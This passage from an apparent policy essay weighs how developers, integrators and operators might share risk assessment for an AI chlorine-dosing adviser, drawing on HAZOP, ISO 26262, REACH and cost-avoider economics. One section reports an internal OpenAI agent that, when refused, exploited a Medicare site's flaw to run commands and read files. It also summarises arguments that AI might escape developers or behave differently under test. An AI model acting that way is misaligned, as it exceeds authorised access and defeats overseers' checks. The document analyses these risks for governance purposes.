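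Their proposals would cover only some of the companies involved in the dosing adviser. An integrator that connects the model to plant data and tools would probably count as a downstream developer, since their definition includes firms that build software around a model. The utility would not, because they exclude organisations that use a model as it is. The duty to test for new dangerous capabilities could also miss an integrator's change that makes the model worse at reading tank levels but gives it no dangerous new ability.

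Williams and colleagues also concede that original developers are unlikely to have the capacity or industry knowledge to adapt their models to many uses, and that they can't predict the risks of every modification. A company that doesn't know enough about water treatment to build a dosing adviser probably doesn't know enough to assess one.

### Harm without a deployment

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and public spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, had not bought or installed the agent.

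Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried to get non-public data from another health agency and failed, then turned to the Medicare site. When the site refused a request, the agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. The agent then read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

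The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the site held only combined statistics. The slow response is more worrying:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent opens non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia notices. |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of training and test runs. |
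| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there notices the email that day. |
| September 11 | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check. |
| September 15 | The staff confirm that the website has the flaw. |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. |
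| September 24 | The government makes the breach public. |

An assessment of Services Australia's own AI deployments would have missed this agent, because the agency had not deployed it. Ordinary security testing might have found the flaw in the website, which the agency's staff confirmed within five days of OpenAI's email. Better monitoring might have detected the agent during the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look at why government systems had not detected it. But the agency would not have learned from any work on its website that a company overseas was training an agent with weakened safeguards and access to the internet.

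OpenAI knew that, or could have learned it by asking its own staff. It could have considered which websites the agent might reach and what the agent might do when one refused a request. Yet OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach in its own records and about four more to report it. It had the best access to the evidence but didn't look in time, which is a reason to give developers a firm duty with a deadline instead of just trusting them to use what they know.

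In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts argued that governments were looking for danger too late. He criticised policies that treat AI like a car, which engineers build and test before anyone drives it on a public road. This works for cars because faulty brakes are little threat to the public until the car is on the road. Korzekwa argued that an advanced AI system might seek influence outside its intended setting while still in development, and might escape by exploiting hardware flaws or manipulating the people developing it.

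Much of his evidence came from simple systems, such as a game-playing program that used a bug to raise its score. The Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face are much closer to what he described, though both fell far short of the catastrophe he had in mind. An operator's review before deployment can't prevent this kind of harm, because the harm happens before any deployment and may affect an organisation that isn't planning one.

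Korzekwa also argues that a system's behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour after release, which weakens the case for relying on developers. In one experiment, a researcher tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by testing each new mutant in a separate environment and removing the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, so they passed. Tests could similarly mislead a frontier developer, however much it knows about the model.

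The Medicare case shows that developers should assess the risks of their own training and internal use, because nobody else can. Assessing a customer's deployment is a different job, and a company that contains its own agents perfectly could still know too little about chlorine, for example, to do it. Lawsuits might do little to enforce the duty to assess internal risks. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law covers internal use, while product liability generally doesn't because the company hasn't sold or distributed anything. But American negligence law protects people against purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances, and an agent that reads a few program files doesn't physically injure anyone.

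### Unknown uses, sales and secrets

A developer can assess some uses of a general-purpose model without assessing them all. Critics of assessment by developers say that nobody could list everything people will do with such a model, and Ramakrishnan agrees that the range of foreseeable uses is vast. But a developer can start with the uses it advertises and the ones named in its contracts. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, already singles out high-risk uses in health, law and finance. The company could test how often its model gets a dose wrong when a qualified person has to approve the answer, without knowing which hospital the person works in.

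Unannounced uses are harder for developers to assess. A technician at the water plant might start using the office's general-purpose assistant to check dosing sums without telling the developer or even a manager. The developer can't assess a use it doesn't know about, and it might not be able to tell the technician from a chemistry student by looking at its logs. The plant's managers can at least ask their staff how they are using the assistant.

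A developer also has an obvious financial incentive to conclude that its model is safe enough. Several lawsuits that Ramakrishnan cites allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch before Google. OpenAI replied to one of the lawsuits that it had tested the model thoroughly, and the allegations remain unproven. An operator that has already decided to cut its night shift may be just as biased, but its mistake affects one plant, while a developer's mistake could affect every customer that relies on its assessment. An outside reviewer could reduce this problem if the developer can't choose which results the reviewer sees.

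The objection that is hardest to answer is that developers would need sensitive information about each site. To assess the dosing adviser at a particular plant, a developer would need to know how the pumps work, which alarms staff tend to ignore and how someone could override the limit, all of which would also be useful to an attacker. If hundreds of utilities sent this information to one developer, a single theft could expose them all, so a utility or its regulator might reasonably refuse to share it.

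Sometimes the developer can bring the model to the site instead. Ramakrishnan cites a Vox report that OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, carried the weights of one of its models to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. The model now runs on a classified network there, with access to secret nuclear weapons data. This keeps the laboratory's secrets from OpenAI, but presumably also prevents OpenAI from seeing how the model fails there.

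## The case for dividing the assessment

No single party has both the developer's records of rare mistakes and the operator's knowledge of the site. Under a layered assessment, each party would assess its own part and pass the result to the others. Carmakers and chemical companies have divided safety work this way for years. Their experience suggests that companies can learn to exchange the documents, but that it is much harder to make sure the contents are sound and somebody acts on them.

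### Separate arguments for the model, the product and the plant

McDermid and colleagues sketch a safety case in four modules, each with its own argument and evidence:

- The general-purpose model: claims about its dangerous capabilities and the guardrails around them, with evidence from tests and deliberate attempts to break it.
- The purpose-specific model: claims about a model that someone has trained or adapted for one job, such as recommending a treatment. If a product searches a store of documents before the model answers, the justification for relying on that search belongs here.
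- The wider system: its hazards, and whether back-up equipment, monitoring and human oversight control them.
- Ethics: the trade-offs between safety, privacy, fairness and other aims, which the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, have to accept.

McDermid and colleagues divide the argument into modules but don't assign each module to a company. The obvious choice is for the developer to cover the general-purpose model, the integrator the adapted product and the operator the wider system. The utility, as operator, would present the whole case to its regulator and cite the other companies' modules where its own argument depends on them. In principle, it could then replace a pump without anyone having to rewrite the developer's module.

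Some safety engineers think a model can't have a safety case. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about military AI, argue that AI companies have borrowed the term and changed its meaning. They say that a safety case needs a stated use and setting, which a general-purpose model lacks, and that the capabilities AI companies test for are not hazards or failure modes in the engineers' sense. They draw a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no certificate for vehicles in general.

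This is a reason not to let a developer declare its model safe, but the developer can still report what it has measured. Khlaaf and West themselves draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that technologists in a democracy should only measure a risk and leave others to decide how much of it to accept. At the water plant, the developer would report how often its model gets a dose wrong, and the utility and its regulator would decide whether that rate was low enough.

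The bigger difficulty is that the developer's module, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, covers the wrong subjects for a water plant. A utility could learn from it that the model refuses to help make a nerve agent, but not how often the model invents sensor readings.

### From a model's faults to a plant's hazards

To connect the modules, McDermid and colleagues suggest that analysis of general-purpose models should produce "deviation classes", which are general ways a model can depart from what people intended. Examples include distributional shift, in which a model meets conditions unlike those it learned from, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly.

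A deviation class helps an engineer work out what to ask, though it doesn't describe an accident. For a self-driving car that learned to drive in France and now has to drive in Germany, the engineer would ask which road signs differ, whether the shared signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size. A smaller sign might be harder to detect from a distance.

Engineers already ask such questions about a plant in a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. People who know the plant take each flow in turn, such as chlorine into a tank, and use a list of prompts to imagine how it could go wrong. McDermid and colleagues list four prompts: omission (nothing arrives when it should), commission (something arrives when it shouldn't), too much, and "other than", which covers the wrong substance. The table applies these prompts to the dosing adviser.

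| Prompt | What could happen | What the developer supplies | What the operator adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No advice arrives | How often the model refuses, stops halfway or goes offline | How long the last setting stays safe, and who on the shift can dose by hand |
| Commission | The adviser changes a dose that nobody asked it to change | Cases in which the model used a tool without an instruction | Whether the product can reach the pump, and whether staff would notice |
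| Too much | The suggested dose is too high | How often the model mixes up units, invents readings or changes its answer when staff reword a question | The pump limit, the second sensor, and how soon the water reaches customers |
| Other than | The advice is for the wrong chemical or the wrong strength | How often the model confuses similar products or overlooks a contradiction in its data | Which chemicals are on site, how staff label the tanks, and what happens if two of them mix |

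A full study would also consider the deviation "too little". The integrator would test which of the developer's deviation classes still occur in the finished product and add other faults to the list, such as an old reading displayed as current.

The last row shows why all three parties are needed. Suppose a supplier delivers chlorine solution at twice the usual strength, but the adviser's standing instructions still give the old figure. The adviser calculates correctly from that figure and suggests double the right dose. The developer knows from its tests that the model usually uses figures in its instructions without checking them. The integrator knows that the instructions contain the figure, and the operator knows about the delivery. If they share this information, they can easily fix the problem by having staff enter the strength of each delivery before the adviser suggests a dose.

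McDermid and colleagues call their proposal speculative and say that researchers still have to work out how to apply HAZOP to general-purpose models. Engineers can identify deviations in a conventional system because it has a narrow job, which a general-purpose model lacks. This problem seems less serious at the plant than in the laboratory. The dosing adviser's job is to keep chlorine within a known range, so deviations are easy to recognise. The developer's list can be fairly vague as long as the integrator turns each item into a test of the product.

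### Combining the numbers

Dividing the work also helps with a weakness in the operator's own trial, which might not include a failed sensor. The integrator doesn't have to wait for a sensor to fail. It can remove a reading from thousands of test questions and count the wrong answers, though it doesn't know how often sensors fail at a particular plant. The operator does, so together they can calculate

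wrong answers per year = the sum, over all conditions, of (answers per year in that condition × error rate in that condition).

The figures below are invented, but they give about the same total as the earlier example.

| Condition | Answers a year (from the operator) | Error rate (from the integrator's tests) | Wrong answers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything working | 3,580 | 0.1% | 3.6 |
| A sensor has failed | 50 | 20% | 10 |
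| The source water has just changed | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Total | 3,650 | | 18.6 |

At ten answers a day, 15 of the year's 18.6 wrong answers fall within seven days. A three-week trial in ordinary conditions would have about an 80% chance of finding no errors, so the utility might conclude that the adviser was far better than it is. The integrator's error rates would also be misleading without the operator's figures, because a plant with old sensors might spend 50 days a year in the conditions described in the second row.

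The utility can now decide to dose by hand on those seven days. If staff catch 19 of every 20 wrong doses, as before, serious accidents fall from nearly one a year to one every five or six years. That is still more than the one every 20 years the utility would accept, so it needs the pump limit as well. The estimate also assumes that staff are equally alert in all conditions, but they may be less alert on a night when half of them are repairing a sensor.

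### When to assess again

Safety engineers have traditionally put most of their effort into the decision to deploy a system and less into later updates. McDermid and colleagues point out that AI developers work much faster than traditional safety engineers, and that users can adapt a model after its release. The parties to a layered assessment therefore need to agree on which changes reopen it, and tell each other when they make one.

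If the developer replaces the model, the integrator repeats its tests. If the error rates stay about the same, the operator can keep its hazard study and update the numbers. If the integrator lets the adviser set the pump directly, the operator has to redo most of the study, because nobody is checking the doses any more. Changes at the plant, such as a new water source, a higher pump limit or a smaller night shift, also call for reassessment. So do near misses, which the utility should report to the integrator and the developer.

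### Car parts designed without a car

The car industry has a formal method for assessing a part before anyone knows which car it will go into. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, a carmaker normally gives its supplier the safety goals, the design of the surrounding system and the conditions in which the part will work. A company developing a chip for many customers has none of this information, so the standard lets it develop the chip as a "safety element out of context".

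Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), an explainer from a testing and certification company, describes the method. The supplier writes down justified assumptions in place of the missing information, derives safety requirements from them, and designs and tests the part to meet those requirements. Its assumptions of use are the conditions it expects the finished car to satisfy, such as limits on timing. The part comes with a safety manual, which ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, defines as a description of the constraints and activities required of whoever installs the part. The carmaker checks the assumptions against the actual car. If one is false, the supplier's safety claims don't cover that car until somebody changes the design or repeats the analysis.

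An integrator could give a water utility a similar manual. It might list three assumptions: no reading is more than five minutes old, the pump cannot exceed a stated dose, and a person with authority to change the dose approves each suggestion. Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review high-risk recommendations is a rough assumption of use, though it applies to a whole industry at a time.

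According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, many component makers were highly critical of the method at first because they often didn't know what their parts would have to work with. Most now produce the large quantity of paperwork it requires, including the list of assumptions. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) examines the difficulties of using the method along a typical supply chain, from the chip maker to the company that builds a system around the chip to the carmaker, much like the chain from developer to integrator to operator. Nouri and Warmuth (2023) surveyed the industry about the method and wrote that knowledge of good practice was still limited even though the standard recommends it.

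McDermid and colleagues also report that the method is difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have one motor in each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or one or two driving only the rear wheels. These arrangements can fail differently. If a motor in a single wheel cuts out, the car may pull to one side, which may not happen if the motor drives a whole axle. The supplier had to consider every arrangement, which was more complicated than analysing one actual car.

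A motor has only a handful of possible positions in a car, whereas a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list. If the out-of-context method was hard to apply to the motor, a developer has little hope of applying it properly to a model. But an integrator sells one product for one job and might have to consider only a few dozen combinations of pumps, sensors and chemicals, which is tedious but possible. The method is therefore a better precedent for the integrator's share of the work than for the developer's. The developer would do better to report deviation classes and error rates than to claim safety under assumptions about every kind of site.

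### Chemicals and their conditions of use

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, has to deal with products that have many uses, including some that the manufacturer has never heard of. A company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes of a hazardous substance a year has to assess its safety and write exposure scenarios. As ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018) explains, an exposure scenario is a set of conditions for making or using the substance, with the measures that control people's exposure to it. (ECHA is the European Chemicals Agency.)

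*Information in the Supply Chain* (2018), the part of REACH that contains Article 31, requires the supplier to attach the relevant scenarios to a safety data sheet, free of charge, by the first delivery. Under Article 37, in *Downstream Users* (2011), a customer whose use falls outside those conditions may describe it to the supplier in writing and ask for it to be included. For a registered substance, the supplier generally has to assess the use within a month or before the next delivery, whichever is later. If the supplier can't include the use because of the danger to health or the environment, it must give the customer and the agency its reasons in writing.

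Otherwise, a customer that uses the substance outside the scenario, or in a way the supplier advises against, must write its own chemical safety report. Under Article 38, it must also notify the agency before starting or continuing the use. Customers that use less than a tonne a year are among those exempt, but they must still consider the risks and control them.

Suppliers and customers must also keep each other informed. A supplier that learns of a new hazard must update the data sheet without delay and send it to everyone who received the substance in the previous 12 months. Article 34 requires customers to pass up the supply chain any new information about hazardous properties and anything that casts doubt on the recommended safety measures.

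Under REACH, a customer who wants to keep a use confidential may have to notify ECHA and write its own report, according to the Chemical Industries Association's *Uses and Exposure Scenarios*. A water utility could similarly avoid telling the developer how its pumps work if it assessed its own use of the adviser and answered to the water regulator for the result. The association adds that a supplier may find it uneconomical to write an exposure scenario for some uses, and should then not supply the substance for them. A developer that didn't want to study dosing could likewise decline to sell its model for that purpose.

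Some features of REACH would work badly for AI. An exemption for small quantities makes sense for chemicals, since less of a substance usually means less exposure. But the billing assistant gives a hundred times as many answers as the dosing adviser, so a volume threshold would probably exempt the dosing adviser, which is the more dangerous of the two. The deadlines are also too long. A customer has up to 12 months after receiving a substance's registration number to meet its duties under Article 37. A developer might replace its model twice in that time, whereas the properties of sulphuric acid stay the same.

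Enforcement of REACH has exposed a more basic weakness, which is that suppliers' safety reports can be wrong. In 2017, inspectors in 29 European countries carried out 898 inspections to check whether companies were writing, passing on and following this safety information. They found at least one infringement at 168 companies, or 18%. ECHA concluded that most companies had systems for passing the information on. But a support team that examined the suppliers' reports found missing scenarios, vaguely described safety measures and doubtful estimates of exposure. Of the scenarios that suppliers sent to customers, 63% were copied from these reports, so the mistakes reached customers too.

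The data sheet is supposed to match the report, so copying is not a fault in itself. The findings can't establish how common bad scenarios are, because the inspectors didn't set out to judge quality and, as ECHA warns, the companies may not represent the whole market. But they do show that companies can obey a rule about passing on information even when the information is poor. A rule that made AI developers publish deviation classes could easily have the same result.

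Customers also have to understand the information they receive. TNO (2022), a Dutch research organisation, recommended simpler safety data sheets, with plainer and shorter material for smaller companies. It thought the person in charge at such a company should be able to apply the measures, or at least realise something needs doing and hire an expert. A small water utility would likewise struggle to understand 200 pages of test results on a language model.

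### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a different division, with three layers of evaluation that take in progressively more context. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system. The systemic impact layer covers the effects on institutions, the economy and the environment.

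They use misinformation as an example to illustrate the layers. A capability test can show how often a system makes false statements. Whether anyone believes these statements depends on who is using the system and how an app labels its output, so evaluators have to study people using it. Whether the public loses trust in the news depends on wider conditions, such as whether fact-checking institutions exist. For the dosing adviser, the corresponding questions might be how often it suggests a wrong dose, how often the night shift approves one, and whether utilities across the country are losing the staff who can dose by hand.

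Weidinger and colleagues give AI developers the main responsibility for evaluating capability. They think companies that build applications are best placed to study human interaction, and that governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study systemic impact. These roles overlap, since independent auditors should also test capabilities and all the parties have some responsibility for each kind of evaluation. Developers should run general tests early and publish the results, so that companies building on a model can judge whether it suits their purpose. A rate of factual error that is tolerable in a creative writing tool may be unacceptable in a news app.

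This scheme has no clear place for the operator. The application developer corresponds to the integrator, which may know how people use its product in general but not how the night shift uses it at one plant. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to study people in real settings such as hospitals, and they say that organisations deploying AI need to be able to suspend a system when a problem appears. But they don't say who should check whether a particular hospital or plant is ready. McDermid and colleagues' module for the wider system covers that check. Weidinger and colleagues' layer for systemic impact covers problems that a hazard study at one plant would miss, such as a national shortage of people who can do the job without AI.

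Weidinger and colleagues also collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of by October 2023. Most tested capability, and very few dealt with human interaction or systemic impact. The survey is now three years old, but Vishwarupe and colleagues found a similar gap across 16 benchmarks in 2026. If each party had relied on existing tests, developers would have had far more to use than anyone else.

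### How a divided assessment can fail

One danger of dividing the assessment is that a system can fail even when every part passes. Weidinger and colleagues describe an older approach to safety in which engineers examined each component separately and treated the combined results as an assessment of the system. They say this doesn't work for complicated systems in which people and software interact freely. Suppose the developer shows that its model adds a warning whenever a reading is missing. The integrator then shortens the answers to fit a small screen, which cuts off the warning, and the utility trains its staff to trust any dose that appears without one. Each party could truthfully report that its part worked as designed.

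The remedy is to make one party, which should normally be the operator, responsible for testing everything together. The operator could unplug a sensor during a drill and see what appears on the screen and how the staff respond. Layered assessment needs someone to be responsible for the final result at least as much as assessment by a single party does, although it is sometimes presented as a compromise in which responsibility is shared equally.

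Each party may also do less because it expects the others to do more. A developer may assume that operators will check every answer, while operators assume that such a famous company must have tested its model. Writing these assumptions down at least makes the problem easier to spot. If the developer writes that it relies on someone checking every answer, but the operator's staffing plan leaves nobody free to do it, a reviewer can find the mismatch by comparing the two documents. McDermid and colleagues see merit in having a separate team write a "risk case" against the safety case and argue it before the regulator, though they acknowledge that sector regulators would have to change how they work. Such a team would look for assumptions that nobody had checked.

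Assumptions can also go unchecked because ticking a box is easier than testing them. The product can check some of them automatically. The adviser could refuse to display a dose when a reading is more than five minutes old, or when it receives no signal that the pump limit is on. Assumptions about people are harder to check automatically, but the operator can still test them by inserting wrong suggestions during a drill and counting how many the staff catch. If they catch 15 out of 20 when the assessment assumed 19, five times as many wrong doses will get through as the utility expected, and it should find that out before an accident happens.

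The integrator is easy to overlook because people tend to discuss AI as a matter between those who make models and those who use them. Without the integrator's share of the assessment, the developer's error rates apply to a model with different instructions and data from the one in the control room. Having the integrator write the product's module solves this only while the integrator stays in business. After that, the utility may be left with a product that nobody is testing against new versions of the model. A utility should decide in advance who would take over the tests, or plan to switch the adviser off.

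Some failures could also spread across many plants at once. If a hundred utilities use the same model, a faulty update could affect all of them in the same week, but each utility's hazard study would treat it as a local problem. Adding a second AI system to check the first may help less than expected. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations, and that two products built on one model may fail in the same way. They would leave individual uses to sector regulators, which know their industries but lack the powers and staff to look beyond them. National AI regulators would advise the sector regulators and look for failures that cross sectors, such as every transport booking system breaking down at the same time.

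This work has to keep pace with the models. Engineers mostly do hazard studies by hand, which McDermid and colleagues consider unworkable because general-purpose AI has so many uses and changes so fast. They want tools that automatically feed simulated faults into a system, and suggest that AI models might help find new deviation classes.

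## Which party can assess the risk at least cost

Dividing an assessment among several organisations costs money, because their staff have to write documents, read each other's and resolve contradictions. A utility might reasonably ask whether it would be cheaper for one party to do the whole assessment. Lawyers and economists have a theory for this kind of choice, originally developed for ordinary accidents.

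### The cheapest cost avoider

In a passage from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) quoted in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi took it as axiomatic that accident law exists mainly to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Some accidents are therefore not worth preventing. A water utility could catch nearly all of its AI adviser's dosing errors by putting a chemist on every shift, but that would be wasteful if the chemists cost more than the errors.

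The cheapest cost avoider is the party that can reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention at the least expense. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) repeats an earlier thought experiment for identifying this party. If an arbitrary person had to pay for the accidents, the cheapest cost avoider would be whoever that person would find it most worthwhile to bribe to behave differently. For example, an insurer that had to pay for every dosing accident might offer money to the developer to retrain the model, to the integrator to cap the suggested dose, or to the utility to limit the pump.

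Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that if bargaining were free, it wouldn't matter whom the law makes responsible, because people could pay each other to be careful. In Medema's (2020) more precise version, if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, they will use resources efficiently whoever holds the rights at the start. Medema adds stricter conditions on people's preferences and wealth for the efficient outcome to be the *same* each time.

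Suppose the law requires a developer to study a water plant. The study would cost the developer $120,000, but the utility could do an equally good one for $30,000. If the developer paid the utility $60,000 to do it, the developer would save $60,000 and the utility would make $30,000. The law would then have determined who paid for the study but not who did it. But if lawyers and meetings cost the two companies more than their combined gain of $90,000, the developer would do the study itself, at four times the necessary cost.

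Bargaining always has costs, so the initial assignment of duties matters. It probably matters less here than in a car crash, because the developer, integrator and utility already have contracts with one another, while drivers who crash are usually strangers. The three parties could correct some badly assigned duties when they renew those contracts, although a small utility may have little influence over a developer's standard terms.

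### Who is best placed to weigh the costs

American courts often judge negligence by a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. To apply the formula, a court has to estimate all three numbers itself.

Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed giving the court an easier task, which was to decide only which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it and to act on that comparison. That party would pay for the accident, whether or not it had been careless. They thought a court could usually tell which party knew more about the risks and the alternatives, even when the court couldn't put a price on them.

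Calabresi and Hirschoff's test matters here because the comparison it calls for is a risk assessment. A water regulator using the test would need to know who could most easily find out how often the dosing adviser is wrong and act on the answer. It wouldn't need to know the error rate itself. Calabresi and Hirschoff designed the test to decide who pays, though, and relied on the prospect of paying to make a party do the analysis. A regulator that imposes a duty to assess can demand the analysis before anyone gets hurt.

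In their examples, the answer depends heavily on what each party can do with its knowledge. One example is a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning with that figure doesn't help users much, because they can't tell whether they are the one in a million. The manufacturer can look for a safer product or develop a test that identifies the people at risk. If it sells a reliable test with the product, the user may become the better party to decide, especially if the product is a cosmetic with many substitutes. But if the product is the only medicine that can save the user's life, identifying the danger doesn't give the user a real choice, and the manufacturer is probably still better placed to decide.

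A developer gives utilities an unhelpful warning if it tells them only that its model invents one sensor reading in every 100,000 answers. If it also supplies test questions that a utility can run with its own data, the utility can find out whether its plant is at particular risk. A utility that can still dose by hand is then in a good position to decide whether to use the model. A hospital that has reorganised its emergency department around a model is in a worse position to decide, because it can't easily go back.

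In another example, a lawnmower manufacturer warns people not to use its mower near rocks but knows that some will. The warning shouldn't free the manufacturer from responsibility for the flying stones. But someone who drives the mower down a road can judge the danger better than the manufacturer can, even if there is a good reason for the trip. A developer's rule that a qualified person must check every high-risk answer is like the warning about rocks if the developer knows that customers routinely ignore it.

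The party that can best analyse a risk may not be the one that can best act on it. Calabresi and Hirschoff concede this in a footnote and say that a court would then have to weigh the parties' advantages. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) note that a later scholar treated the best analyst and the best actor as separate criteria. At the water plant, the developer may be best at discovering that the model confuses units, but the utility can limit the pump.

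### One party's care or both

Sometimes the cheapest solution requires precautions from more than one party. Let x be what one party spends on precautions, y what the other spends, p(x,y) the probability of an accident given both, and L the loss if it happens. The aim is to choose x and y to minimise

x + y + p(x,y)L.

The answer depends on how one party's care affects the usefulness of the other's. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call it joint care if more care by one party makes the other's more useful, and alternative care if it makes the other's less useful. They reserve the term "least-cost avoider" for extreme cases of alternative care, in which only one party should take any care. For instance, if two barges are about to collide, it may be enough for either one to change course.

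The table gives invented figures for two hazards at the water plant. Either accident would cost $2 million.

| Hazard | Precautions | Yearly spending | Chance of an accident in a year | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A huge dose | None | $0 | 10% | $200,000 |
| | Integrator caps the suggested dose | $1,000 | 0.5% | $11,000 |
| | Utility limits the pump | $5,000 | 0.5% | $15,000 |
| | Both | $6,000 | 0.4% | $14,000 |
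| An invented reading | None | $0 | 10% | $200,000 |
| | Integrator flags doubtful readings | $20,000 | 9% | $200,000 |
| | Utility gives staff time to check | $30,000 | 8% | $190,000 |
| | Both | $50,000 | 1% | $70,000 |

For the huge dose, the integrator's cap alone is cheapest, because adding the pump limit would cost $5,000 and reduce expected losses by only $2,000. For the invented reading, flagging answers and giving staff time to check them each help little alone. Staff need the flags to know which answers to check, but will ignore them if they have no time. Using both precautions reduces the total cost by almost two-thirds.

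The size of the loss also affects how many precautions are worthwhile. If a huge dose would cause $20 million of damage, the pump limit would save $20,000 a year beyond what the cap saves, and the plant should have both. When the same product moves from a village to a city, it can therefore become worth having two precautions instead of relying only on the cheapest cost avoider.

Even when either party alone could prevent an accident, a badly chosen rule can leave prevention to the party with higher costs. In Calabresi and Hirschoff's example, one party can prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the potential victim can prevent it for $50. If victims get no compensation whenever they could have prevented an accident for less than the harm it caused, the first party may leave prevention to the victim. The accident is still prevented, but for $45 more than necessary. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa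 show that if neither party knows the other's costs, each may spend too little to prevent the accident.

The formula also works if x and y stand for money spent on assessing risk. Assessing many hazards requires joint care, as with the failed sensors, where the integrator's error rates were of little use without the operator's figures. If the pump can't deliver a harmful dose, the utility can do most of the assessment alone, and much more cheaply, because testing a pump is easier than testing a language model.

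### The cost for a thousand utilities

Developers have an advantage in testing the model because they need to do it only once for all their customers. Calabresi and Hirschoff make the same point about a $100 safety device that prevents ten equally bad accidents and so costs $10 per accident prevented.

Suppose 1,000 utilities want to use the same dosing adviser. For simplicity, leave out the integrator, or treat its work as part of the developer's. All these figures are invented:

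| Task | Cost to the developer | Cost to an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how the model fails | $2 million, once | $200,000 at each utility |
| Study a site | $120,000 per site | $30,000 per site |

If the operators assess everything separately, each spends $230,000, for a total of $230 million. If the developer assesses everything, it spends $2 million on the model and $120 million on the sites, for a total of $122 million. If the developer tests the model and the operators study their own sites, the total is $32 million plus the cost of coordination.

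The split saves $90 million compared with the developer working alone, or $90,000 a site. It remains cheaper as long as coordination costs less than that. Coordination means explaining the developer's results to the utility, answering its questions and checking that the two parts of the assessment fit together. The saving would cover many meetings, but misunderstandings could also be costly. If dividing the work created a 5% chance at each site of a $2 million accident that a single assessor would have prevented, the expected loss would be $100,000 a site, which is more than the split saves.

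The ranking changes when there are only a few sites. With n sites and a coordination cost of c at each, the totals are

operators alone = $230,000 × n

developer alone = $2,000,000 + $120,000 × n

split = $2,000,000 + ($30,000 + c) × n.

If coordination costs $20,000 a site, the totals in millions of dollars are:

| Sites | Operators alone | Developer alone | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.15 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
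| 15 | 3.45 | 3.80 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 23 | 14 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 230 | 122 | 52 |

Having the operators work separately is cheapest for up to 11 sites. Beyond that, splitting the work between them and the developer is cheapest. Having the developer work alone is cheapest only if coordination costs more than $90,000 a site and there are at least 19 sites. This suggests that a product for a handful of unusual plants may not justify a large testing programme by the developer. Some of the developer's tests would also help customers in other industries, which would spread their cost further, but the 5,000 test questions about chlorine would not help a hospital.

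The result depends on what each utility spends to test the model. If each operator could test it for less than $92,000 instead of $200,000, the 1,000 operators would together spend less than a developer working alone. Splitting the work would still be much cheaper than either, because operators working alone would each test the same model.

The saving comes mainly from doing the tests once, and someone other than the developer could do them. The utilities' trade association, for example, could hire a laboratory, which might spend $5 million because it would have to discover things the developer already knows. The total before coordination would then be $35 million, only $3 million more than if the developer had done the tests. A thousand utilities might gladly pay an extra $3,000 each for tests by someone who isn't trying to sell them the model. The laboratory would still need access to the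 model, and perhaps to some of the developer's records, to test it properly.

Frequent updates strengthen the case for central testing but make coordination more important. If the developer releases two new versions a year and each needs a full set of tests, central testing costs $4 million a year, while separate testing by the utilities costs $400 million. Most site studies could stay in use if the plants hadn't changed. But if each utility had to spend $20,000 on coordination after each release, coordination would cost $40 million a year, ten times as much as central testing. A standard format that made it easy to see what had changed could save more money than better testing methods.

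All these totals assume that every party does equally good work. Calabresi's approach counts the cost of accidents as well as the cost of the study, so an operator's $30,000 study saves money only if the operator has the skill to find dangerous faults.

### Securities firms and careless users

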